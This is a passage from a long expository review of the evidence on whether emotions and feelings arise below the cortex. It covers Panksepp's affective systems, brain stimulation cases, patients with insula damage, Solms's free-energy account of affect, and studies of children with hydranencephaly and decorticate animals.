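Merker explains how the midbrain might weigh needs and targets, but not why we should think it feels anything. Affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion, has more direct evidence. Small electrical currents deep in the brain can make animals behave emotionally, and the animals then seek or avoid the current. Similar currents have made people suddenly sad or afraid. Some patients still have feelings after losing most of the cortex that researchers usually associate with them.

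### Panksepp's seven systems

Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who coined the term "affective neuroscience", argued that all mammals share seven emotional systems below the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals, such as FEAR and PLAY, to show that he meant only the basic circuits, because the ordinary words also cover the thoughts and memories that come with an emotion. The table follows the list in Solms and Panksepp.

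| System | What it drives an animal to do | Feeling Panksepp links to it |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore and forage | Eager interest |
| LUST | Mate | Sexual pleasure |
| CARE | Look after its young | Affection |
| PLAY | Romp with others | Joy |
| FEAR | Freeze or flee | Fear |
| RAGE | Attack | Anger |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Seek company when separated | Grief |

The circuits run from the periaqueductal grey up into the forebrain, which sends signals back down to control them. Panksepp put hunger, thirst and other bodily needs in a separate group, and sensory feelings, such as disgust at a taste, in another.

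Researchers identified the systems largely by electrical stimulation. They place a thin electrode below an animal's cortex, let the animal wake up, and pass a small current. At some sites, the animal does something organised and recognisable, such as attacking or fleeing.

This shows only that the site can produce the behaviour. To find out whether the animal cares about the current, researchers then let it switch the current on or off, or stimulate it only in one part of the cage. Solms and Panksepp say that wherever stimulation produces a coherent emotional behaviour, it also works as a reward or a punishment. If the current only moved a rat's legs, the rat would have no obvious reason to avoid the place where it happened. Panksepp concluded that the current puts the animal in a state that feels good or bad.

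This is much better evidence than the behaviour alone, but it depends on the assumption that only a feeling can reward or punish. Severed spinal cords also learn from rewards, and few people think they feel anything. Some reward researchers avoid the assumption. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, Kent Berridge and colleagues put "liking" in quotation marks when writing about animals, to leave open whether the animal experiences anything.

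Most of the stimulated animals had a cortex, which might have produced the feeling. Panksepp replied that stimulation still rewards animals that have lost their cortex, and that rats without a cortex still play. The systems therefore probably don't need the cortex to work, but we can only infer from the animals' behavior whether they feel anything.

### Sudden sadness and fear in people

Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes deep in the brain, and they test the electrodes while the patient is awake, so patients can say what the current feels like. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression. One contact on her electrode relieved her Parkinson's symptoms. When the doctors switched to another contact two millimetres lower, in the left substantia nigra, she looked deeply sad within seconds, began to cry and said she no longer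 wanted to live. The feeling went away within 90 seconds of the current being turned off.

*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) cites a similar report by Blomstedt and colleagues, also of a single patient, who became severely depressed during stimulation of the substantia nigra. Wilent and colleagues (2010) reported a case involving fear, in one patient who was awake while surgeons placed electrodes in the hypothalamus. Stimulating the ventromedial nucleus on either side caused a panic attack. The deeper the electrode went into the nucleus, the less current it took to cause an attack, which suggests that the nucleus itself was responsible and not a neighbouring structure.

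These are only three patients, and doctors wrote about them because their reactions were so unusual. But their cases show that a current in a small area below the cortex can cause an intense feeling with nothing in the person's life to explain it.

As with the monkeys woken through the thalamus, the current may have acted through the cortex. Bejjani's team scanned the woman's brain during stimulation and found increased blood flow in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Her sadness might have arisen there. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies how the brain responds to threats, makes the same argument about the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Stimulating it can make people afraid. In a passage that Solms and Panksepp quote, LeDoux says this happens because the amygdala activates networks that supply working memory with signals the person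 then labels as fear, not because the amygdala itself feels fear. In his view, feeling fear requires this higher-order processing in the cortex.

LeDoux therefore prefers to call the deep circuits in animals "survival circuits". Most researchers who study human emotion treat it as several loosely linked parts. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* lists feeling, thought, action, outward expression and changes in the body, and notes that they can operate partly independently. A brainstem circuit might therefore produce a racing heart, a frightened face and the urge to run, while the feeling of fear occurs elsewhere or not at all.

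Solms answers that the cortex can't generate the feelings, because the emotional responses survive without it. But everyone who has described a feeling caused by deep stimulation had a cortex, and no animal or child without one can describe anything. The test that Michel singled out, restoring lost pain by stimulating below the cortex, would come closest to combining a description of a feeling with the absence of a cortex.

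Solms also points out that most psychiatric drugs act on chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which come from cells in the brainstem. But those cells release them throughout the brain, including the cortex, so the drugs' effects don't show where mood arises.

### Damasio: feeling the state of the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio distinguishes emotions from feelings. An emotion is a set of automatic changes in the body and attention. In fear, for example, the heart speeds up, adrenaline rises and the face changes. A feeling is the experience of the resulting state of the body. Damasio thinks feelings evolved because they make an animal attend to how well its body is doing and learn what helped or harmed it.

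On this account, the brain needs a map of the body's condition. Signals from the organs, blood and skin first come together in the parabrachial nucleus, near the top of the pons, and in the periaqueductal grey. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, then builds a more detailed map. Damasio thinks both levels can contribute to feeling. In a commentary on animal pain, Damasio and Damasio conclude that human feelings don't depend only on the cortex. Solms and Panksepp make the stronger claim that feelings are both generated and felt below the cortex.

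The neuroanatomist Bud Craig proposed instead that all feelings come together in the cortex, in the front part of the insula, and that this region is the basis of a "sentient self". If he is right, people who lose the insula on both sides should stop having feelings.

### Patients who lost the insula

Herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, sometimes destroys the insula on both sides. *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) describes a patient who had lost both insulae entirely. The patient still felt pain, pleasure, hunger, thirst, sadness and compassion. The infection had spared the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch and the position of the body.

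*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes another patient, R, who lost even more of the areas that researchers link to feeling. An illness in 1980, when he was 28, destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active during pain and emotion. It also destroyed his amygdala on both sides and much of his medial prefrontal cortex, particularly on the right. Most of the remaining insula was abnormal, and its activity didn't rise and fall with that of the areas it normally works with.

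Philippi and colleagues tested whether R was aware of himself, which demands more than simply having experiences:

- They secretly put black make-up on his nose and brought him to a mirror 15 minutes later. He wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there.
- He looked at 32 photographs, half of which included him, and correctly said whether he was in each one. He did this perfectly on two days in a row.
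- He found it more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he did it himself, as most people do.
- When he was moving a shape on a screen, he could tell how much of the movement was under his control as well as healthy people could.

R had lost some self-knowledge. He couldn't form new memories, and his picture of his own personality seemed to date from before his illness. He had also lost his sense of smell without realising it. He couldn't smell a lemon when he was blindfolded, but insisted that he could once he saw it.

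Solms and Panksepp present an interview with a patient whose insula, they say, was completely destroyed. The questions and answers are almost identical to those in the interview with R that Philippi and colleagues published, so it is probably the same interview. If so, the patient still had about a tenth of his insula. The patient in the 2013 study is the better example of someone who feels without an insula.

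*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) tested how R, whom it calls Roger, responds to pain. On four days he put a hand in water at 0°C and moved a slider to show how strong or how unpleasant the pain was. He reached the top of the scale in three tests, and in the fourth he pulled his hand out just before he got there. In warm water, he reported almost no pain. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and he shouted more than people usually do. The healthy men were 29 years old on average and Roger was 55, so the comparison isn't exact, but there is little doubt that he was in pain.

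Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the areas Roger lost help control pain, which would explain why he seemed to feel more of it than other people.

### What these patients still had

Roger's case is a serious problem for Craig's theory, but a much smaller one for the cortical account. He still had most of the cortex at the back of his brain, including visual areas and much of the parietal lobe. His primary somatosensory cortex was intact on both sides. On the left he also had his secondary somatosensory cortex, where activity closely matches how much pain people feel, and a strip of cortex next to the missing cingulate. Any of these areas might have produced his pain, but so might his brainstem and thalamus, which were largely undamaged. Feinstein and colleagues tried to find out which areas were involved by scanning him while he was in pain, but he couldn't keep still.

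Roger's brain might also have reorganised itself in the decades after the infection. Feinstein and colleagues think this is likely for pain, because pain is so important for survival. Carers reported that Roger seemed aware of himself within two weeks of his illness, which leaves little time for reorganisation, but nobody tested his pain that early. Feinstein and colleagues point out that the areas he lost can't be strictly necessary for feeling pain if other areas can take over, but those other areas may be cortical.

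Cases of other patients suggest that the cortex contributes to the unpleasantness of pain. People with asymbolia for pain can recognise a painful stimulus but don't seem to mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since 1928. The damage often includes the lower parietal lobe, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the neighbouring part of the insula. In the best-known study, six patients had strokes that damaged the insula on one side. Feinstein and colleagues note that the strokes usually damaged nearby areas too, and that no one has reproduced the result in other patients with insula damage.

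Asymbolia counts against the view that the brainstem alone makes pain unpleasant. Defenders of that view could reply that the damage that causes asymbolia disrupts the brainstem's own pain circuits, just as removing a cat's visual cortex can disable an intact colliculus. That is possible, but they would need to show it. Patients with asymbolia also kept most of their cortex, so we can learn from their cases which parts of it affect pain, but not whether a brain needs any cortex to feel pain.

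### Solms: feeling when habit fails

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, builds on Panksepp and Damasio. He starts from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps quantities such as temperature within survivable limits. Most of this regulation happens without feeling. People don't feel their blood pressure being adjusted, and Solms doesn't think thermostats are conscious. He thinks we feel a need when our automatic responses aren't enough and we have to work out what to do.

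*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Merker's, in which animals are trapped in a burning building and automatic breathing isn't enough. An animal that relied on instinct alone would survive only if it happened to do the right thing. An animal that can feel itself suffocating can try something, notice whether the feeling gets better or worse, and change course before it dies.

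According to Solms, a feeling therefore registers how well a need is being met in a situation the animal couldn't predict. It is unpleasant when the animal becomes less certain of meeting the need, and pleasant when it becomes more certain. He calls consciousness "felt uncertainty". We feel only the needs that have priority at the moment. Unless the need becomes urgent, someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it.

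Solms thinks the periaqueductal grey is the main structure that evaluates how things are going, and that the brainstem's arousal systems then adjust how strongly the rest of the brain responds. In his view, these adjustments are themselves felt, so the arousal systems do more than keep the cortex active.

### Surprise and precision

Solms expresses the theory in the mathematics of the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its central quantity is surprise, which measures how improbable an observation is according to the animal's own model of its body and the world:

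surprise = −ln P(o)

Here o is the observation, P(o) is the probability the model gives it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Surprise is measured in nats. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6 nats. Surprise in this technical sense doesn't imply that anyone feels surprised. The model also gives healthy states a high probability, so a fever is surprising even for someone who has had it for days.

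Suppose the preferred body temperature is 37°C, and the model expects readings to follow a bell curve around it with standard deviation σ. The distance from 37 then adds this much to the surprise of a reading:

(o − 37)² ÷ 2σ²

For a reading of 39, the result depends on how much variation the model allows:

- If σ is 0.5, it is (39 − 37)² ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 8 nats.
- If σ is 1, it is (39 − 37)² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 nats.

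The total also includes a term for the width of the curve, which is less than one nat in both cases.

Precision is the inverse of the variance, ω = 1/σ². It is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the same two-degree error counts four times as much in the first. Precision represents the brain's confidence in a signal. For example, the brain should give more weight to sight than to hearing in daylight, and less at night. Solms thinks the brainstem sets precision by changing how strongly neurons respond to errors.

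*What is mood?* explains that a brain can't calculate surprise directly, because that would take too much computation. It can instead reduce free energy, a quantity that is never lower than surprise. In Solms's simplified version, which leaves out a constant, free energy is F = ½(ωe² − ln ω), where e is the error and ω is the precision. The animal can lower F by acting (for instance, moving into the shade), revising its prediction, or changing the precision. Solms identifies the last of these with affect.

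The third option is a problem because an overheating animal could reduce its free energy by giving the temperature error less weight, without cooling down, and die. If the error stays at 2 degrees, F falls from about 7.3 when σ is 0.5 to 2 when σ is 1 and 1.2 when σ is 2. Solms says that evolution fixes what the body expects about its vital needs, and that experience can't override these expectations. This is sensible, but it isn't in the equations. He still needs to specify how much of the precision of a vital need is fixed, and how much can vary from moment to moment as a feeling.

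### Choosing between plans

Surprise concerns an observation the animal already has. To choose what to do next, it has to compare possible futures, and for this the theory uses expected free energy. Solms describes it as uncertainty about the consequences of an action. One standard formula, for a plan π, is:

G(π) = D[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

The first term, risk, is the difference, D, between what the animal expects to observe if it follows the plan, Q(o|π), and what it prefers to observe, P(o). The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty, H, about what the animal would observe in each hidden state s that the plan might lead to. A plan scores badly if it is likely to end somewhere harmful, or somewhere the animal's senses give it little information.

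Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overheated animal prefers a body temperature of 37°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. If it stays put and pants, it expects to reach 38°C, with the same standard deviation. If it goes to a river, it expects to reach 37°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. The risk is 2 nats for panting and about 0.8 nats for the river. If the ambiguity is the same for both, the animal should go to the river, even though it is less certain of the result. On Solms's theory, it should start to feel better as it becomes more confident that the river will cool it down.

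This account describes how an animal could choose well, but a device could make the same calculation without feeling anything. Solms accepts that minimising free energy does not distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones. He thinks the difference arises when an animal has several needs whose priorities keep changing.

### Why needs can't be added together

Solms and colleagues imagine an animal that scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If these were amounts of the same thing, they would add up to 16 out of 20 for total need. The animal could then lower its total by escaping the heat without getting more oxygen, and it would suffocate. No amount of cooling makes up for a lack of air, so the animal has to keep track of each need separately.

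Solms and colleagues suggest that feelings may have different qualities because needs differ in kind, as height and weight do, and not only in amount. Being too hot, for example, feels nothing like being short of breath. They accept that an animal must still reduce everything to a single number, expected free energy, when it chooses between plans. But the animal calculates that number from a model that keeps the needs separate and requires each to be met.

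Keeping needs apart doesn't require experience, though they are right that a simple total would be a dangerous guide. A car has separate gauges for fuel and engine temperature because a full tank can't make up for an overheated engine, but the car doesn't feel anything. Solms would say that the car doesn't set its own priorities or act to keep itself going. A machine could be built to do both, and his group is developing an artificial agent along these lines. That wouldn't settle whether the agent feels anything, which is the question the theory is supposed to answer.

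### Can a feeling be unconscious?

Solms's most ambitious argument is about the hard problem, the question of why any physical process should be accompanied by experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that we could explain everything vision does and still not know why seeing feels like something. Solms agrees about vision, because people can perceive and learn things unconsciously. But he thinks feeling is different, because "a feeling that you cannot feel" makes no sense. He argues that if we explain what feeling does, we have also explained why there is experience.

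"Feeling" can mean two things here. If it means an experience, then a feeling can't be unconscious, but we don't yet know that the process in the brainstem is a feeling. If it means a process that registers how well a need is being met and uses this to guide choices, then the brainstem may well have feelings, but whether they are conscious is an open question. Solms's conclusion follows only if both meanings describe the same thing, so he needs to prove that they do.

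He and his colleagues come close to admitting this. In 2019 Solms wrote that unconscious processes could conceivably do the same job, but that evolution happened to use conscious ones, just as it happened to give us legs when there are other ways to move. In 2026 Solms and colleagues approvingly cited the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that an "affective zombie", a creature with all the functions of feeling but no experience, is logically impossible. It is hard to see how both claims can be true. If an unconscious process could do the job, then describing the job doesn't explain why we are conscious.

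They also argue that feelings matter in a way colours may not. Someone whose experiences of red and green had always been swapped might behave just like everyone else, but someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would seek out injuries and soon die. They concede in a footnote that this shows only what affect must be like if it is conscious, not that it has to be conscious.

### From the theory back to the brainstem

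Even if Solms is right about what feelings do, they need not occur in the brainstem. The equations don't refer to any part of the brain, and the cortex could do the same calculations. His evidence for the brainstem comes from the effects of brain damage. Damage to the brainstem's arousal system ends all consciousness, whereas losing the cortex, he says, leaves basic feelings intact. He calls this a double dissociation, the standard evidence in neuropsychology that two functions are separate.

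A double dissociation would require each kind of damage to spare what the other destroys. Damage to the brainstem spares neither kind of consciousness, so Solms describes a one-way dependence. That dependence would also exist if the brainstem only powered the cortex, as a power supply powers a screen. The important claim is that feelings survive the loss of the cortex, because they could not if the cortex produced them. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of several such theories, also traces Solms's choice of the brainstem to children with hydranencephaly, who stay awake and seem to show emotions.

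## What do children and animals without a cortex show?

If the cortex produces experience, a child with hydranencephaly, who has almost no cortex, should feel nothing. But families of these children say the children are happy, frightened and in pain at different times, and some doctors who have examined such children agree that they are conscious. The children can't describe what they feel, so the dispute is about how to interpret their behaviour and whether their little remaining cortex could explain it.

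### What hydranencephaly destroys

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, and a sac of fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. *Hydranencephaly* (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the condition affects about one in 5,000 continuing pregnancies. Most of these fetuses die before birth, and *Unveiling what is absent within* puts the rate at birth at fewer than one in 10,000.

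The most likely cause of hydranencephaly is a blockage of the internal carotid arteries, which supply most of the hemispheres. The tissue they feed dies, usually in the second trimester, and the body reabsorbs it. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Myers tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of monkey fetuses and returned them to the uterus. The monkeys were born with hydranencephaly, mostly when the operation took place early in pregnancy. In people, possible triggers include infections, cocaine use during pregnancy and the death of a twin that shares the placenta. Some autopsies have found normal carotid arteries, perhaps because a blocked artery reopened after the damage.

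Other arteries supply the back and base of the brain, so the brainstem, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia usually survive. Some of the cortex often does too. Pavone and colleagues list 22 cases from an earlier review, in which part of the occipital lobe, at the back, survived in 19, part of the frontal lobe in 12 and part of the temporal lobe in six. This tissue may not work. Merker points out that it may have lost its connection to the thalamus, and that microscopy sometimes shows it to be scarred or malformed. "Children without a cortex" therefore usually means children who have very little cortex, much of which may not function.

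A baby with hydranencephaly may seem healthy at first. It sucks, swallows and kicks, and doctors sometimes don't diagnose the condition for months. Seizures, abnormal muscle tone and feeding problems then appear. Merker thinks doctors are too pessimistic about these children because they see them mostly during this difficult first year. Some children stabilise with medication and a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the head.

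They can also live much longer than many doctors expect. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, plotted the survival of 357 people with the diagnosis, the oldest of whom was 35. A small and fairly constant proportion died in each age band. The curve may overstate survival, because the data came from an online support group that parents were probably less likely to join if their baby died within days. It still shows that the 35-year-old was not an isolated exception.

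Doctors can also confuse hydranencephaly with severe hydrocephalus, in which fluid squashes the cortex without destroying it. Pavone and colleagues describe a study of ten infants, five with each condition, all treated with shunts. The infants with hydrocephalus improved markedly and those with hydranencephaly did not. If a few children with hydrocephalus were misdiagnosed with hydranencephaly, they could make it look less disabling than it is.

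### Four children examined at home

The strongest evidence comes from the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues Holmes and Byrne, who examined four children in 1999. Earlier descriptions came from hospitals and institutions, but Shewmon's team saw the children at home with their families. The team concluded that all four were conscious by the usual standards of a neurological examination. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, says the children interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

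The setting probably made a difference. In Aleman and Merker's later survey, 75 caregivers described how their child tells strangers from familiar people, and 60% of the answers included withdrawal, avoidance or distress around strangers. One child went still and looked down, and another behaved as if asleep. A doctor who sees such a child for ten minutes in a clinic could easily conclude that the child isn't conscious.

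Trained examiners saw these children directly, which makes the study better evidence than a parent's account. But it covers only four children, and in 2014 Aleman and Merker still knew of no other such published examination. The usual standards for judging consciousness depend on responses such as turning towards a voice. If the brainstem can produce these responses without experience, a child could meet the standards without feeling anything.

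### What 108 caregivers reported

Barb Aleman founded the support group that supplied the survival data. Between March 2006 and May 2007, she surveyed parents and other caregivers through the group and a related website, which together reached about 200 families. The 108 who took part answered up to 408 questions, mostly about practical care. Aleman and Merker analysed the 106 that might bear on consciousness. These are some of the answers:

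| Question about the child | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% | 4% |
| Can hear? | 93% | 0% (7% didn't know) |
| Knows immediate family? | 91% | 9% |
| Smiles? | 89% | 11% |
| Recognises certain voices? | 88% | 12% |
| Is aware of the surroundings? | 81% | 19% |
| Responds to own name? | 66% | 34% |
| Understands what people say? | 38% | 62% |
| Can see? | 31% | 30% (39% said "sometimes") |
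| Can make choices? | 27% | 73% |
| Reaches for objects? | 26% | 74% |
| Uses any words meaningfully? | 14% | 86% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 9% | 91% |

Asked about general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable". Two couldn't tell.

Aleman and Merker had fair or high confidence in an answer only if at least 75% of caregivers agreed. They used those answers to describe a typical child, who hears well but sees poorly, can tell family from strangers, and smiles and cries in appropriate situations. They argue that such a child can't be in a vegetative state.

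The portrait is slightly more generous than their own rule allows, because it includes two behaviors that didn't reach the threshold. One is responding to one's own name, which only 66% of caregivers reported. The other is reacting to conspicuous objects, but 76% answered no to the question cited as support. That question asked about reactions other than turning the head or eyes, and 66% had said their child turned its head, so the portrait may not be far wrong.

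The survey has larger weaknesses. The caregivers were volunteers, 29 of the children had already died, and Aleman and Merker knew little about each child's brain beyond the diagnosis. Some of the reported behaviour is also very simple. More than half of the written answers about other reactions to sound mentioned startling, which is a reflex.

One finding concerns absence seizures, the brief lapses that led Penfield and Jasper to look for consciousness below the cortex. Sixty per cent of caregivers said their child sometimes drifted into blank, unresponsive spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child is awake throughout, so what returns at the end must be consciousness. But it might be responsiveness, and whether responsiveness comes with experience in these children is disputed. Recordings during the spells would still be valuable,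 because an absence seizure in a child with no working cortex would show that such a lapse doesn't require abnormal activity to spread across the cortex.

### Merker's week with five families

Merker got to know these families before the survey. In February 2003 he joined an online group for parents, and over the next few years he read more than 26,000 of their messages and saved about 1,200 informative ones. In October 2004 he spent a week with five families at Disney World and filmed four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old, and Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that they were missing roughly 80% of their brains.

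He saw children turn towards sounds, smile and laugh when they seemed pleased, and arch their backs and cry when they didn't. Playing with a familiar adult could take a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on favourite toys.

The last two examples are the most interesting because they suggest that a child had learned what its own actions would do, but they are not typical. In the survey, only 31% of caregivers said their child could use switches on purpose, and the same proportion said their child could build up play in the way Merker describes. Merker had no control group and already favoured a theory that predicted what he saw. He also kept only about one message in 20, choosing those he found revealing. His observations help show what the more able children may do, but the survey gives a better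 idea of the rest.

### A girl with no tissue above the thalamus

In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper published a detailed account of a girl born without cerebral hemispheres. He filmed her behaviour, which included smiling, and examined her brain under the microscope after her death. According to Merker, Gamper found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and the thalamus hadn't worked.

The smile therefore came from the brainstem. Merker also notes that children with hydranencephaly smile and laugh the way other people do, not the way other apes do, so he thinks the human brainstem has abilities specific to humans.

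This is a single case from a century ago, but it rules out surviving cortex more firmly than any brain scan could. It is weaker evidence about feeling. If the brainstem alone can make a child smile, the smile doesn't show that the cortex is at work, but it might also be an automatic movement with no pleasure behind it. Merker's theory predicts that a child like this would be conscious if there were no further complications, but Gamper's case doesn't test that prediction.

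### Rats, cats and mice without a cortex

Experimenters can remove an animal's cortex, an operation called decortication, and check afterwards how much they took. Researchers have studied the effects most thoroughly in rats. Merker relies mainly on a 1990 study by Whishaw, who found that decorticate rats in an ordinary cage look normal to a casual observer once they have recovered, although an expert can spot differences in their posture and movement.

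Rats without a cortex stand, climb, hang from bars and sleep in normal positions, as Vanderwolf and colleagues reported in 1978. They also eat, groom, swim and defend themselves. Pellis and colleagues (1992) and Panksepp and colleagues (1994) found that they play. Both males and females can mate with normal partners, although parts of the mating sequence are missing or clumsy (Carter and colleagues, 1982; Whishaw and Kolb, 1985). Females that lost their cortex as newborns are imperfect mothers but can raise their pups to maturity. Oakley found in 1983 that decorticate rats did as well as normal rats on several learning tests. Skilled movement is more impaired, and Whishaw and Kolb reported in 1988 that only some aspects of it survive.

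Cats that lose their cortex in infancy move about purposefully and find their way by sight and touch. In a 1976 study by Bjursten and colleagues, these cats learned to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze by telling two visual signals apart.

Researchers can now also breed mice that never develop most of their cortex. In *Cognition Without Cortex*, Zheng, Turan and colleagues tested such mice in a branching labyrinth and in a maze the researchers could rearrange. The mice also lacked a hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. *Life without Cortex* concludes that mice can escape, chase, navigate and learn without either structure, though they learn more slowly. The mice were clumsy with their front toes, and after fleeing from a threat they failed to take shelter.

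Stanford researchers bred mice that lacked much of the cortex and hippocampus, then filled the space with brain organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from human stem cells (Cara, 2026, *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*). Without the organoids, the mice survived but had problems, including with memory. The organoids prevented some of these problems.

Structures below the cortex can evidently organise most of what a rodent does in a day. This makes the cortical account somewhat harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that a rodent without a cortex feels anything. If a rat loses all experience along with its cortex, experience must make surprisingly little difference to how a rat mates, plays and defends itself. Those who agree with Michel that such behaviour can be unconscious will accept this, but others will find it hard to believe that a playing rat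 feels nothing.

### Could the surviving cortex be responsible?

The most obvious objection to the evidence from the children is that they still have some cortex. Merker replies that their abilities don't match the parts that survive. Visual cortex often remains, while auditory cortex almost never does. If the remaining cortex were responsible for their abilities, the children should see well and hear badly, but the opposite is usually true.

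What remains below the cortex fits better. The auditory pathway through the brainstem is intact, but the optic nerve is often damaged because it gets its blood from a branch of the same arteries that fail in hydranencephaly. Pavone and colleagues say that the optic nerves often survive, though they also report underdeveloped optic nerves and damaged retinas in some patients.

The argument about hearing is good, because children who recognise a voice without an auditory cortex must be using another part of the brain. The argument about vision is weaker, because a child with a damaged optic nerve will see badly however much visual cortex it has. Neither argument shows that the remaining cortex contributes nothing to experience. The brainstem could process a sound, and a surviving patch of frontal cortex could then produce the experience of it.

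Small amounts of cortical tissue can also function in unusual places. *Position-independent emergence of neocortical neuron molecular identity, connectivity and function* describes mice in which a mutation left many cortical neurons outside the cortex. The displaced neurons formed working sensory maps, and the mice could still tell sensations apart when the researchers silenced the normal cortex. Nobody has shown that this happens in hydranencephaly, but the mouse result is a reason not to dismiss a cortical remnant because it is small or misshapen.

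A fairly simple study could test the objection. If the remaining cortex explains the children's responsiveness, those with more working cortex should be more responsive, and those with none should be unresponsive. Aleman and Merker had no scans to compare with the caregivers' answers. For now, the best reply is Gamper's case together with the animals, whose loss of cortex experimenters could check.

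### Could the brain have reorganised?

These children lost their cortex before birth, when the brain is most adaptable, so perhaps their brainstems took over work that a normal brainstem never does. Early damage can have unusual results. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* (Giaschi, Good and Wong, 2003) describes a 21-year-old man who had extensive damage to both occipital lobes from birth and no primary visual cortex. His vision was very poor, but he had a remarkable ability to see fast-moving objects.

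Merker answers that the children's behaviour can be explained without reorganisation, because animals that lose their cortex as adults also behave purposefully. That is true of many basic behaviours in rats. But the mothers that raised their pups and the cats that learned the maze had lost their cortex as newborns. Sprague's cats, which lost their visual cortex later, regained the ability to turn towards things but not to tell patterns apart. The tests differed, but the contrast suggests that the age at which the cortex is lost matters for some abilities.

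If the objection is right and the children's brainstems reorganised to produce experience, then tissue below the cortex can produce experience, which the cortical account denies. The objection would show only that a normal brainstem may not do this, and that we can't learn what an intact adult's brainstem contributes by studying these children. The cortical account would still hold only if the reorganised tissue were leftover cortex, which is the previous objection.

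### Do caregivers see more than is there?

Parents who look after a severely disabled child for years want to believe that the child knows them. Aleman and Merker checked the parents' answers for this bias and found some evidence against it. Parents would be pleased to report hugs or kisses, yet 74% said their child gave none. Most also said their child had never peered around an obstacle, although some movements could easily be interpreted that way. And they correctly identified vision as the damaged sense, though they probably didn't know the neurological reason.

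These checks suggest that the caregivers were honest and observant about what their children did, but they are weaker evidence that the caregivers interpreted the behaviour correctly. Someone can report accurately that a child cries during an injection and still be wrong that the child feels pain. Of 85 written answers about how the child showed pain, 70 mentioned crying or something like it. So the figure of 96% for pain is good evidence that the children cried, and the caregivers inferred pain from the crying, as any of us would.

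Blinded tests could at least show whether the children tell people apart. For example, researchers could play recordings of a child's mother and of a stranger, and ask observers who can't hear them to judge from the child's face which one was playing. Aleman and Merker wrote in 2014 that nobody had done even systematic long-term observations of these children.

The closest thing to a controlled test is in *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* (2007), which compares the vision of five children without cerebral hemispheres with that of 30 healthy infants. The test is based on where a child looks, so it doesn't depend on parents' opinions. Two of the five could fix their gaze on a target and follow it with their eyes and head if it stayed within 5 degrees of the centre of vision. A third followed a moving face or a striped drum, but not a spot of light.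 None of the five responded to anything further out, whereas the healthy infants had almost the full visual field of an adult.

The result supports most caregivers' reports that their child saw poorly or only sometimes. It fits Merker's theory less well. The superior colliculus normally helps us turn towards things at the edge of vision, so one might expect these children to keep some peripheral vision. Damage to the optic nerve could explain why they didn't.

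Pavone and colleagues found that a three-year-old girl with hydranencephaly had a normal electrical response to sounds in her brainstem, while her EEG was almost flat. These results confirm that sound signals reached her brainstem and that she had little cortical activity, but they don't establish whether she consciously heard anything.

### Responding without feeling

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says these children are plainly conscious in the sense of being awake and responding to the world, but that it is much harder to tell whether they have experiences. In *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, he published a letter from a grandmother who had raised a child with hydranencephaly to the age of four. She appreciated this distinction but thought he had "ignored reality".

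Her frustration is understandable, because the standard can seem impossible to meet. We normally accept that a crying baby is upset, although babies can't report their feelings either. But with a baby we have an extra reason, which is that it has the same kind of brain as people who can tell us they feel pain. On the cortical account at least, children with hydranencephaly don't have that kind of brain.

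*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes checking whether the children's sleep has phases that differ as REM and non-REM sleep do. Such phases would be evidence that the children have experiences, presumably because people dream most in REM sleep. But the brainstem drives REM sleep, so a child might go through that phase without dreaming. A child could also feel pain while awake and never dream, so a lack of such phases wouldn't show that the child has no experiences.

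A lone reflex such as startling is very weak evidence that a child without a cortex feels anything. Calming down for one person and not another, or crying until someone comes, is harder to explain, because the child has to combine what it senses with what it wants. Merker identifies this kind of coordination with experience. People who reject his theory can still see the behaviour as some evidence of feeling, though how much depends on what they already believe about the brainstem. No behavioural test will persuade someone who thinks that all behaviour without a cortex is unconscious.

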